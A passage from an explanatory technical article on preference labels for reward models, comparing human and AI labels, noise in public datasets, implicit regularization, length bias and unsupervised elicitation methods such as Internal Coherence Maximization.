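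Here n is the number of labels that bear on one kind of comparison, which can be far smaller than the dataset. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons might contain thousands about everyday advice and a dozen about tax law. Human labels could then be better for the advice and AI labels for the tax law.

At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, 64 human labels cost as much as about 710 AI labels. Even so, if the developer spends the same amount on either kind of label, the crossover rises only from 64 human labels to 82, because extra AI labels reduce the variance but not the bias. Asking the same model again doesn't remove the bias either. When Lee and colleagues sampled several written rationales for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences, agreement with people fell.

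Human variance seems to average out roughly as the formula assumes. If two people agree 72% of the time and opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, the majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs.

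Squared error penalizes mistakes about the size of a preference. When only the order of the responses matters, estimating 75% instead of 70% does no harm, and a 5-point bias reverses only pairs where people are within 5 points of an even split.

### Measured variance and bias

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured both bias and variance while building cheap substitutes for human labelers. It defines variance as how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source, and bias as how often the majority of four AI labels differs from the majority of four human labels. Both are error rates, so they don't fit directly into the formulas above.

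The researchers also trained policies on 10,000 pairs labeled in different ways. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's responses with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Labeler | Variance | Bias | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 0 by definition | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Pool of 13 AI labelers, plus 25% random flips | 0.43 | 0.35 | 43% |

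The starting model won 44% of the time. The two AI labelers had similar bias, so the seven-point gap between their policies suggests that variance in the labels affects policy quality. The crowdworkers' labels produced the best policy even though they varied far more than GPT-4's. We would expect this if there were enough labels to average out the variance, since averaging does not remove bias.

However, the five-point lead for human labels is only about twice its standard error, and each figure comes from a single policy. The judges came from the same pool of crowdworkers who had labeled the training data, which favors human labels. The researchers also tuned the KL penalty separately for each policy, and the penalty they chose for the human-trained policy was ten times stronger. The ties that Lee and colleagues found on summaries and helpfulness are at least as plausible a guide to results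 with a larger dataset and a well-chosen labeler.

The figure of 0.33 probably overstates GPT-4's bias, because the majority of four people is itself a noisy standard. A person would differ from the majority of three others 35% of the time if the population split 73–27 on every pair. Two separate panels of four people from that population, with ties broken at random, would disagree about 29% of the time, so a second panel of people would look almost as biased as GPT-4 by this measure.

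### When people are biased too

Human labels are unbiased by definition only if the goal is to predict what the labelers would choose. As a measure of which response is more accurate or more useful, they are biased too.

Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the response containing a list 69% of the time. A longer answer may cover more, so only the preference that remains between responses of equal quality is bias. Confidence and flattery are harder to count than words or bullet points, but Lambert and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* list them among the things that sway labelers.

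With a bias of b_h in the human labels and b_a in the AI labels, the crossover becomes

n = (v_h − v_a) / (b_a² − b_h²)

Keeping the AI labeler as before, with a bias of 0.05, gives the following.

| Bias in human labels | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 labels |
| 0.03 | 100 labels |
| 0.04 | 178 labels |
| 0.05 or more | None, because AI labels are better at every n |

If people are at least as biased as the model, their labels never become the better choice, however many are collected. This could easily be true of style. Dubois and colleagues' AI labelers preferred longer responses 64% of the time and lists 63% of the time, much like the people they imitated. If the two biases are equal, however, AI labels are better only because they are less noisy, and a reward model trained on either kind will favor length by the same amount.

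The result can differ for other qualities, such as whether a medical answer is correct, and it depends on who does the labeling. Annotators in the Skywork experiments who could look up facts presumably had a smaller bias than crowdworkers who only read two responses. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Probabilities instead of choices

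The model that always picks the majority choice overstates the size of the preference, which agreement rates don't measure. On the 70–30 pair, it picks A every time, which implies that 100% of people prefer A. As an estimate of the share who prefer A, its labels have zero variance but a bias of 0.30, so three or more human labels give a lower mean squared error. In a Bradley–Terry model, the correct score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, but training on a pair that always gets the same label pushes the gap up without limit.

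A soft label of 0.7 avoids this because it shows that A is ahead and by how much, without the randomness of a single vote. Averaging human choices would take 84 labels to bring the typical error down to 5 percentage points. Soft labels also make close calls count less than clear ones, as Afzali and colleagues' confidence weights do.

All of this depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. If a model reports 0.95 where people are split 70–30, its bias is 0.25, and four human labels together give a better estimate. Models can be overconfident, so a developer should check their probabilities against pairs that several people have labeled.

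People can also say how strongly they prefer a response, but training often discards this information. Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers marked about 18% of their chosen responses as only slightly better, but the researchers treated these choices like any others. Stiennon and colleagues collected confidence ratings on a nine-point scale and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including. Lee and colleagues compared training on soft AI labels with training on plain human choices, so their results reflect the format of the labels as well as their source. A fairer test would use soft human labels too, such as the share of several people who chose each response.

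### Retraining on a model's own labels

A reward model trained on single human labels may also label its own training pairs more accurately than the original labels did, because training averages out random errors. A developer can then replace the original labels with the model's predictions and train again.

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) shows why a model's predictions can be more accurate than the noisy labels it was trained on, using predicted classes rather than probabilities as the new labels. Suppose a straight boundary separates two classes, with a gap between them, and a random share of the labels is wrong. A model trained on these labels makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. Far from it, the model predicts the right class even for examples that were originally mislabeled, so its labels there are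 more accurate than the original ones.

Retraining adds no information about the examples, so it can help only if the first round of training left some of the information in the noisy labels unused. Das and colleagues prove that it helps when the flip rate e is slightly below one half and the number of examples is at least on the order of d/(1 − 2e)², where d is the number of features. With fewer examples, the first model's predictions may be no better than the labels. The benefit grows as the labels get noisier and as the classes move farther apart.

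They added privacy-protecting noise to the labels, then tested two versions on image and news classification. One version retrained on all the model's predictions, and the other only on examples where the prediction matched the original label. The table shows percentages for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, at three levels of noise.

| Original labels correct | Predictions correct | Predictions correct where they match the label | First model's test accuracy | After retraining on all | After retraining on matches |
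|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.6 | 59.3 | 76.2 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| 57.1 | 81.6 | 92.7 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| 76.7 | 89.3 | 95.9 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.7 |

Keeping only the matches worked best in every row, even at the highest noise level, where it left 31% of the data. Similar reasoning applies to preference labels. If 70% of the labels are right, the model is right on 85% of pairs, and their errors are independent, then the two match on 64% of pairs, and 93% of those matches are correct.

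The independence assumption is the weak point, because the model learned from the same labels. The labeler with the stronger length bias in the earlier table is right 80% of the time overall, but only 44% of the time when the better response is shorter. A flexible learner trained on its labels always picks the longer response on those pairs. Keeping only the labels that match the learner's choices therefore discards every correct label on those pairs and keeps every wrong one. The dataset looks cleaner because its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but every remaining label now favors the longer response.

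Das and colleagues did not test preference data, and in their main experiments they used a validation set with clean labels to decide when to stop training. A developer retraining a reward model would need a similar validation set and should separately check the kinds of pairs where bias is likely.

### How noisy public datasets are

The case for replacing human labels is stronger if many of them are wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite studies that estimate noise above 20% in many preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) estimates noise rates from almost zero to nearly half in five public datasets.

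| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The estimates are counts of labels flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a trained classifier's predictions and marks the ones that look wrong. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were errors.

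The format of the data may explain much of the range. Pan and colleagues' reward models classify each response on its own as good or bad. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF suit this approach because they include ratings for individual responses. HH-RLHF consists of pairs, and its 321,600 samples are about twice the roughly 160,000 comparisons that Wu used. This suggests that each pair became two samples, with the chosen response counted as good and the rejected one as bad.

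If the chosen response is labeled good and the rejected one bad, a fine answer that lost to a slightly better one is labeled bad, and a classifier that sees it alone will call it good. Suppose the quality of the two responses is random and a labeler always picks the better one. The chosen response is above the median in quality only three quarters of the time. A classifier that calls every above-median response good and the rest bad would therefore contradict a quarter of the labels, even though the labeler picked the better response every time.

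Other results also suggest that the 39% for HH-RLHF is not a rate of random errors. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of held-out labels. But the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels matched more than 70% of held-out labels on both the helpful and the harmless parts of this data.

The low estimates need as much care as the high ones, because a classifier trained on labels that favor length won't flag that bias as error. The 6% estimate for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, shows that its labels are fairly predictable, a sign of low variance more than of low bias.

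Whether a label counts as noise also depends on its purpose. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If they had the same split on every pair, about 17% of labels would go against the majority. A developer who wants one model for everyone might treat those labels as errors, but most of them could be correct for a developer who wants to know how divided people are.

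## Implicit regularization: why training does not reproduce every wrong label

A large reward model has enough parameters to memorize every label in its training set, right or wrong, but in practice it fails to fit many of them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, using the same labels in a different order each time, and averaged the ten score gaps between the two responses in each training pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favored the response that the label had rejected.

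Many of those labels were probably wrong. The researchers sorted held-out pairs by the same average and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 pairs where the reward models contradicted it most strongly, and on 96% of the 500 where they supported it most strongly. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so its disagreement doesn't prove that a label was wrong.

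Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others without any explicit penalty. In debates about noisy labels, people use the term for four effects, and the evidence for them in reward models varies widely.

| Effect | What happens | Evidence in reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong patterns first | Training fits widespread patterns in the labels before rare ones | Indirect: many suspect labels stay unfitted |
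| Early stopping | Training ends before the model fits scattered wrong labels | Direct: accuracy often peaks and then falls |
| Benign overfitting | The model fits wrong labels but still judges new examples well | Very little: mostly theory and small models |
| Label-noise regularization | Constantly changing errors steer training toward flatter solutions | None: adding wrong labels has generally lowered accuracy |

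### Strong patterns before weak ones

Models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Linear regression shows exactly why this fits some patterns sooner than others. Suppose a model predicts labels from a weighted sum of uncorrelated features, with every weight starting at zero and a loss of half the average squared error. For one feature, let w* be the weight that best fits the labels, and let L be the average squared value of the feature across the training data. With a step size of h, each step changes the current weight w to

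w + hL(w* − w)

Each step therefore closes a share hL of the remaining distance to w*. After t steps,

share fitted = 1 − (1 − hL)^t

L is an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the features vary together. When features are correlated, the same formula applies to particular combinations of them, one for each eigenvalue.

A feature that is 1 or −1 in every comparison has L = 1, and one that is 1 or −1 in one comparison out of a hundred and 0 in the rest has L = 0.01. With h = 0.1, 50 steps fit 99.5% of the common pattern (1 − 0.9^50) and about 5% of the rare one (1 − 0.999^50).

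| Steps | Common pattern (L = 1) | Rare pattern (L = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5% |
| 500 | 100% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99% |

A wrong label that contradicts the labels of similar examples behaves like a rare pattern. To fit it, the model has to use details that few other examples share, which gradient descent learns late. But the speed of learning does not depend on whether a pattern is true. If one comparison in a hundred depends on whether a legal answer cites a repealed law, the model learns that valid consideration as slowly as it learns an equally rare error.

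### Stopping before the wrong labels fit

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a version of this for a neural network with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters, that all members of a cluster have the same correct label, and that only a limited share of the labels in every cluster is wrong (at most a quarter for two classes coded as 1 and −1). A wide enough network then reaches a point in training where it predicts the correct label for every training example, including the mislabeled ones. The number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of clusters. The errors within a cluster don't have to be random.

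The proof relies on how far the network's weights must move to fit the labels. If two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels, the network can fit both only by turning a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output. Li and colleagues show that this requires moving the weights a distance roughly proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the distance between the inputs. Early in training, the weights have moved little, so the network can fit only what neighboring examples have in common.

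Their experiments used images. They replaced half the labels on a set of handwritten digits with random ones and trained a network with 4.8 million parameters. When they stopped training early, the network gave the correct digit for nearly all the training images. After 200 passes through the data, it had fitted the random labels and did worse on new images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the network's loss clearly separated wrong labels from right ones when 30% of the labels had been replaced, but the two groups overlapped at 50%.

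Real reward models also get worse with too much training. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy on training and held-out comparisons rose together during the first pass through the data. In later passes, training accuracy kept rising while held-out accuracy leveled off and then fell slightly. In another run, held-out accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps of 32 comparisons each, just short of one full pass.

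Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found the same with AI labels. They had a small model label about 4,000 comparisons for harmlessness, then trained larger models from the same family on those labels. With more passes over the data, the larger models' accuracy fell toward that of their labeler. GPT-2-XL dropped below GPT-2-Base, the 91% accurate model that had labeled its data. The researchers also proved that the difference between a learner's error and its labeler's error is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. Fitting the labels more closely therefore leaves a learner less room to improve on them.

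A model can overtrain before it has seen any example twice. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments on ChatGPT's comparison data, learners much larger than their labeler often reached their best accuracy well before the end of a single pass through the data. Repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain the later drop in accuracy. The learners had probably begun to learn the labeler's regular mistakes, which formed a weaker pattern than the correct judgments but were common enough to affect how the learners judged new examples.

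Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap in those experiments, but finding that moment required correct labels. On OpenAI's language tasks, using correct labels to decide when to stop gained 15 points over training to the end. Using agreement with the weak labels gained only about 5, because a learner scores higher on that measure when it copies the labeler's mistakes. Early stopping therefore works best for developers who have some clean labels.

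### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

A model can fit every wrong label and still predict well on new examples, which researchers call benign overfitting. For example, suppose a linear model is trained on ten accurate summaries, nine labeled 1 and one wrongly labeled −1. Each summary has a shared feature that marks it as accurate and a private feature that no other summary has, both with a value of 1. Many combinations of weights fit all ten labels exactly, but gradient descent starting from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

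In that solution, the shared feature has a weight of (9 − 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.73. The private features make up the difference, with a weight of 0.27 for each correctly labeled summary and −1.73 for the mislabeled one, so the model reproduces the wrong label perfectly. A new accurate summary has none of those private features, so it scores 0.73 and the model accepts it.

Overfitting becomes harmful when private details are strong and examples are few. If the private features have a value of 10, the shared weight falls to 8/(10 + 100), or 0.07. A slight accidental resemblance between a new summary and an old one could then outweigh it. With 1,000 summaries and the same 10% of wrong labels, the shared weight returns to 0.73.

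Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a much more extreme result for linear classifiers. As the problem grows, the labeler's accuracy approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. The learner fits every label and could represent the labeler's rule exactly, but its accuracy on new examples approaches 100% if it has enough labels. With too few, it also approaches 50%. A model that can repeat the labeler's errors on new examples therefore won't necessarily do so. The proof assumes that the features are normally distributed and that the true pattern stands out more in the learner's features than in the labeler's. In practice, that advantage would come from pretraining.

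*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a learner that develops its own features during training. The artificial examples contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with irrelevant noise. The labeler is a linear network that can use only the easy signals. In one experiment, 40% of examples had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The labeler was right on nearly all examples with an easy signal and guessed on the rest, so its accuracy was 85%.

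The learner can do better because some examples contain both signals. The labeler gets these right from the easy signal, and the learner, a two-layer network, can use the correct labels to learn what the hard signal means. About three quarters of the labels on examples with a hard signal are right, so the hard signal is a usable pattern despite the labeler's guesses. The outcome depended on the amount of data.

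| Labeled examples | Early in training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Fits the labels faster than it improves on new examples | Fits every label; no better than the labeler (harmful overfitting) |
| 2,000 | Fits the labels faster than it improves on new examples | Fits every label; better than the labeler (benign overfitting) |
| 20,000 | Almost perfect on new examples; rejects the wrong labels | Fits more of the wrong labels; loses accuracy on new examples |

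Oh and colleagues prove the results for scarce data and the early success with abundant data. They observed the later decline only in experiments, where accuracy often fell to the labeler's level or lower, but their explanation for it is persuasive. With a logistic loss like the one used for reward models, a label changes the model less once the model predicts it confidently. Correct labels therefore have little effect after the learner has fitted them, while wrong labels on hard examples still have a strong effect. Eventually these wrong labels can outweigh the more numerous correct ones, and the learner unlearns the hard signal.

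A test on modified images of handwritten digits fits the theory only loosely. Compared with its labeler, the learner was 1.4 points less accurate with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The learner's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across five runs, depending on the number of examples, so the rise and fall may be partly chance. Nobody has shown which of these situations describes a large reward model. Wang and colleagues saw a slight decline in later passes, which suggests that fitting more labels did only limited harm, but they measured it on held-out labels that also contain errors.

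### Can noise itself improve training?

The boldest claim about implicit regularization is that wrong labels can make a model better than clean labels would. The theoretical support for this claim comes from training with artificial noise. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) added a new random error to each numerical label every time the network used it. These changing errors keep shifting the weights randomly even after the network fits the true labels. The shifts are larger at weight values where a small change has a large effect on the output, and on average the weights drift away from those values.

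In one test, small networks learned to draw a curve through 12 points. Five runs without noise, each from different starting weights, produced five different, irregular curves, while ten runs with noise all produced much the same simple curve.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that such training behaves as though the loss included an extra penalty on sharp solutions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. The strength of the penalty is

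step size × noise variance / batch size

Doubling the step size or halving the batch size doubles the strength of the implicit regularization. This result holds for classification losses as well as squared error, once the network is close to fitting the labels.

Preference data differs from this setup because a wrong label stays the same on every pass. The model can fit it, and once it does, that label no longer perturbs the weights. Blanc and colleagues point out that their noise is equivalent to giving each example two copies with conflicting labels, which no model can fit exactly. Several people who disagree about the same pair would create something similar, but most pairs in preference datasets have only one label. Training a reward model for one pass uses each wrong label only once, but the drift toward simpler solutions takes far longer than fitting the labels, so one pass leaves little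 time for it.

Experiments with language models also provide no evidence that noisy labels improve accuracy. When OpenAI's researchers added random noise to a weak model's labels, the learners copied the labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Randomly swapping labels in preference data generally made reward models less accurate, although Shen and colleagues saw one model's confidence become more realistic. If AI labels sometimes beat human ones, a benefit from noise is the least likely of the four explanations.

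### Label smoothing and confidence losses

Developers can also deliberately limit the effect of wrong labels, for example with label smoothing, which replaces each label with a soft label of 1 − α. With α at 0.1, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a score gap of 2.20, so memorizing details that make the model ever more certain about that pair does less to reduce the loss.

Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of smoothing depends on the kind of pair. On the tenth of their data with the lowest average gaps, where most labels were probably wrong, smoothing and reversing the labels each reduced the damage. Smoothing had almost no effect on pairs where the two responses were about equally good, but it helped a good deal on the tenth with the largest gaps. With ordinary labels, the training loss on those clear-cut pairs quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose,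 because the model was relying on surface patterns. Smoothing prevented this drop in training loss and improved held-out accuracy.

With random flips, the results are less consistent. Smoothing helped in one of Chowdhury and colleagues' two film review tests and hurt in the other.

The confidence loss from OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments goes further by mixing the learner's own judgment into the label. The target is

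(1 − α) × labeler's probability + α × learner's choice

where the learner's choice counts as 1 or 0. Suppose the labeler gives response A a probability of 0.6, the learner favors B, and α is 0.5. The target for A is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.3, so the label now supports the learner's choice. OpenAI raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest learners, which gave them time to learn from the labels before their own choices counted for much.

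The large gains that OpenAI reported with this loss came from language tasks in which the learner was far larger than the labeler. EleutherAI tested it with a 0.5-billion-parameter labeler and an 8-billion-parameter learner. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but two statistical tests of the overall improvement gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, too high to rule out chance. Luck alone would produce 16 or more wins only about 1.3% of the time, so it probably did worse on the other five datasets by larger margins than it typically won by.

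EleutherAI also tested other ways of favoring the learner's judgment. It tried penalizing uncertain predictions, training only on examples where the learner was unsure, and retraining a fresh copy on the learner's own labels, but none of these consistently improved results. Dropping the 10% of labels that conflicted most with a simple classifier built on the learner's internal activations made results worse. OpenAI's results suggest that the confidence loss does little at these model sizes, so the replication doesn't contradict the earlier gains. Most of EleutherAI's datasets were language tasks that OpenAI had used, so its results are weak evidence about reward models.

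### When the bias is the strong pattern

These effects protect a learner only if wrong labels form weaker patterns than right ones. Length bias forms a strong pattern because nearly every pair of responses differs in length. In the linear example, length would have an L close to 1, and gradient descent would learn it almost immediately. After 50 steps, the model would have learned 99.5% of the length bias in its labels and 5% of a rare but genuine consideration, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Stopping after 10 steps would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1.

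Length is also a useful shortcut on real data. *RRM* (2024) found that about 60% of the chosen responses in its training data were longer than the rejected ones, so a model that always picked the longer response would be right about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues' reward models scored between 68% and 79% on their own data. A shortcut this accurate could therefore account for much of a reward model's advantage over guessing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that when the longer response won, a model can rank the pair correctly by length alone, without understanding either response.

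OpenAI's researchers tested the effect of easy errors on language tasks by creating several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. With random errors, learners often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's natural errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest examples, the copying began much sooner.

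In a more extreme version, the researchers wrote the weak model's answer into each question, which made its labels trivial to copy. The share of the performance gap that learners recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with the ordinary loss, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss helped little because the learner's early, confident predictions already contained the weak model's errors.

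Wang and colleagues reversed the labels that ten reward models contradicted. This method has the same weakness as retraining on a model's own labels. If all ten models give longer responses higher scores, reversing the labels strengthens that bias.

Length bias is especially hard to correct because some of the preference for longer answers is justified. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that an accidental correlation doesn't adequately explain the bias, since longer answers can also contain more information. The paper therefore requires only that a reward model not score a wrong answer higher for being wordier, not that it ignore length altogether.

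Suppose a length weight of 0.2 is justified, but fitting the labels gives 0.5. Gradient descent learns the full 0.5 because the justified 0.2 and the 0.3 of bias lie along the same direction. In the linear example, the weight passes 0.2 after about five steps, when the model has learned about 40% of any other common pattern and only 0.5% of a rare one. Stopping then would leave the model undertrained on everything except length, and training longer would give length too much weight.

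The labels alone don't provide enough information to correct the bias, and a crude correction can also remove the justified part of the preference for longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two correction methods. One balances the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the training data, and the other splits the reward into a length score and a quality score. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

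## How much of the gain comes from what the model already knew

The explanations so far assume that a learner gets its knowledge of good answers from the labels. A rival explanation is that a language model already has a concept of a helpful answer from pretraining, and the labels only determine which of its concepts it learns to use. Choosing a concept takes much less information than learning one, so errors in the labels would do less harm.

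For example, suppose a model could judge answers by helpfulness or by formality, and the labelers want helpfulness. On 25 pairs where the two concepts disagree, labels that are right 70% of the time have a 98% chance of matching helpfulness more often than formality. Learning what helpfulness means from labels alone would take far more labels.

If this explanation is right, a pretrained model should be able to produce useful preference labels without any human labels.

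### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It turns each comparison into claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for a set of true/false labels that fit together. The score of a set is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

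To compute mutual predictability, the method hides one label, puts the other labeled claims in the prompt, and takes the log of the probability that the pretrained model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and sums the logs. If the model predicts each of four labels with probability 0.9, the sum is 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. With a probability of 0.6, it is −2.04. The weight α starts at 50.

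Two labels contradict each other when they can't both hold, such as when "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both labeled true. Without a penalty for contradictions, the search can score well by giving every claim the same label, which is easy to predict. This almost always happened on comparisons of chat responses when the researchers removed the penalty.

Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

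1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the existing labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If its score is lower by D, keep it with probability e^(−D/T), where T falls as the search goes on.
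5. Repeat, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels in order to correct early mistakes.

With the researchers' settings, a set that scores one point lower has a 90% chance of being kept at the start and a 43% chance after 2,000 steps. Keeping some worse sets helps the search escape from a poor early choice. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the same pretrained model on the labels it produced. The method needs no human labels, but people still write the claims and the consistency rules.

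### How good the labels were

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Alpaca contains comparisons of chat responses, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and in GSM8K the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct.

| Labels used for training | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% | 90.9% | 77.0% |
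| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| One person per example | 65.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Correct labels | Not reported | 92.0% | 78.1% |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to preference labels. Each test label was the majority of four human labels, while each human training label came from one person. ICM's 2.5-point lead is therefore over training on individual people's labels, and the comparison favors a model that predicts majority opinion. The lead is also modest for a test of 933 examples, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

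GPT-4o's labels did about as well as human ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgment of helpfulness, since ICM did better with a model that wasn't trained on such data.

They also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labeled 5,000 comparisons with the pretrained version of the model, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then scored both assistants' responses with another Anthropic reward model. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code.

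The reward models were less evenly matched. With 5,000 comparisons, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ICM-trained model was slightly more accurate. Careful human labels therefore still helped the stronger model, especially on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models scored close to chance.

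### Two controls

Wen and colleagues tested whether learners do well on ICM labels simply because they tolerate errors. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but random errors, and put examples from each set in the prompts of pretrained Llama models. The models did substantially better with the ICM labels on every benchmark, so accuracy alone does not determine how useful labels are.

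This differs from the weak-to-strong experiments, in which learners coped better with random errors than with a weak model's natural mistakes. In those experiments, the learner was usually more capable than the labeler and could lose accuracy by copying it. With ICM, the labeler and the learner are the same model. If its concept of helpfulness matches people's judgments on 68% of pairs, labels that follow the concept are 68% accurate, and training on them leaves the concept intact. The wrong labels repeat mistakes the model would have made anyway. Random errors would contradict the concept on pairs where it was right, and they have little chance to average out in a prompt with at most a few hundred examples.

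The other control tested a preference that no pretrained model could guess. The researchers built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. ICM did no better than chance. A search for coherent labels can find a concept of a good poem, but it can't learn that a particular person likes poems about the sun, which human labels would reveal immediately.

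Results on moral judgments fall between these extremes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to several kinds of moral question. With Llama 3.1 8B, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday right and wrong, but only from 52% to 60% on which of two outcomes is more pleasant. The method was the same, so the difference probably reflects how clearly the model represented each concept. On most of the tasks, models fine-tuned on ICM labels performed about as well as those fine-tuned on human labels.

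### How little it takes to bring out a concept

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) found that much simpler methods work nearly as well. On Alpaca, with one randomly labeled example in its prompt, Llama 3.1 70B came within a percentage point of its performance with correct labels. A random label contains no information about what people prefer, so the improvement must come from showing the model what the task looks like.

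On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels stopped at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. The researchers closed most of this gap by removing contradictions from the model's predictions and feeding the resulting predictions back as examples for another round. Across the benchmarks, this procedure recovered 83% to 100% of the improvement from prompts with correct labels, without directly maximizing mutual predictability. A researcher supervising the follow-up work wrote in a comment on the online summary of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that mutual predictability now seemed less likely to be essential.

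The follow-up also raises doubts about ICM itself. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. They report that other researchers had similar trouble. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to share a label, so that result was not fully unsupervised.

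The most important limit on this explanation is the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points. Most of their simple unsupervised methods did not improve, and some fell to near chance. They did not test ICM at this size. A few thousand labels may mostly bring out a concept the model already has, while tens of thousands can teach it something new. Most datasets used to compare human and AI labels were of the larger size, so existing knowledge is unlikely to fully explain those results.

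### When the existing concept is the wrong one

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which methods like ICM succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the true data well. When it doesn't, the most coherent labels can be wrong, because the model may have found a different concept from the one people had in mind.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, showed how this can happen. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether political statements were true, using data in which truth was unrelated to political leaning. Nearly every method they tried produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In another test, they added a note to each mathematics problem that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution.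 The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. They did not test ICM, but they tested a method that needs less computation and also reuses the model's own predictions.

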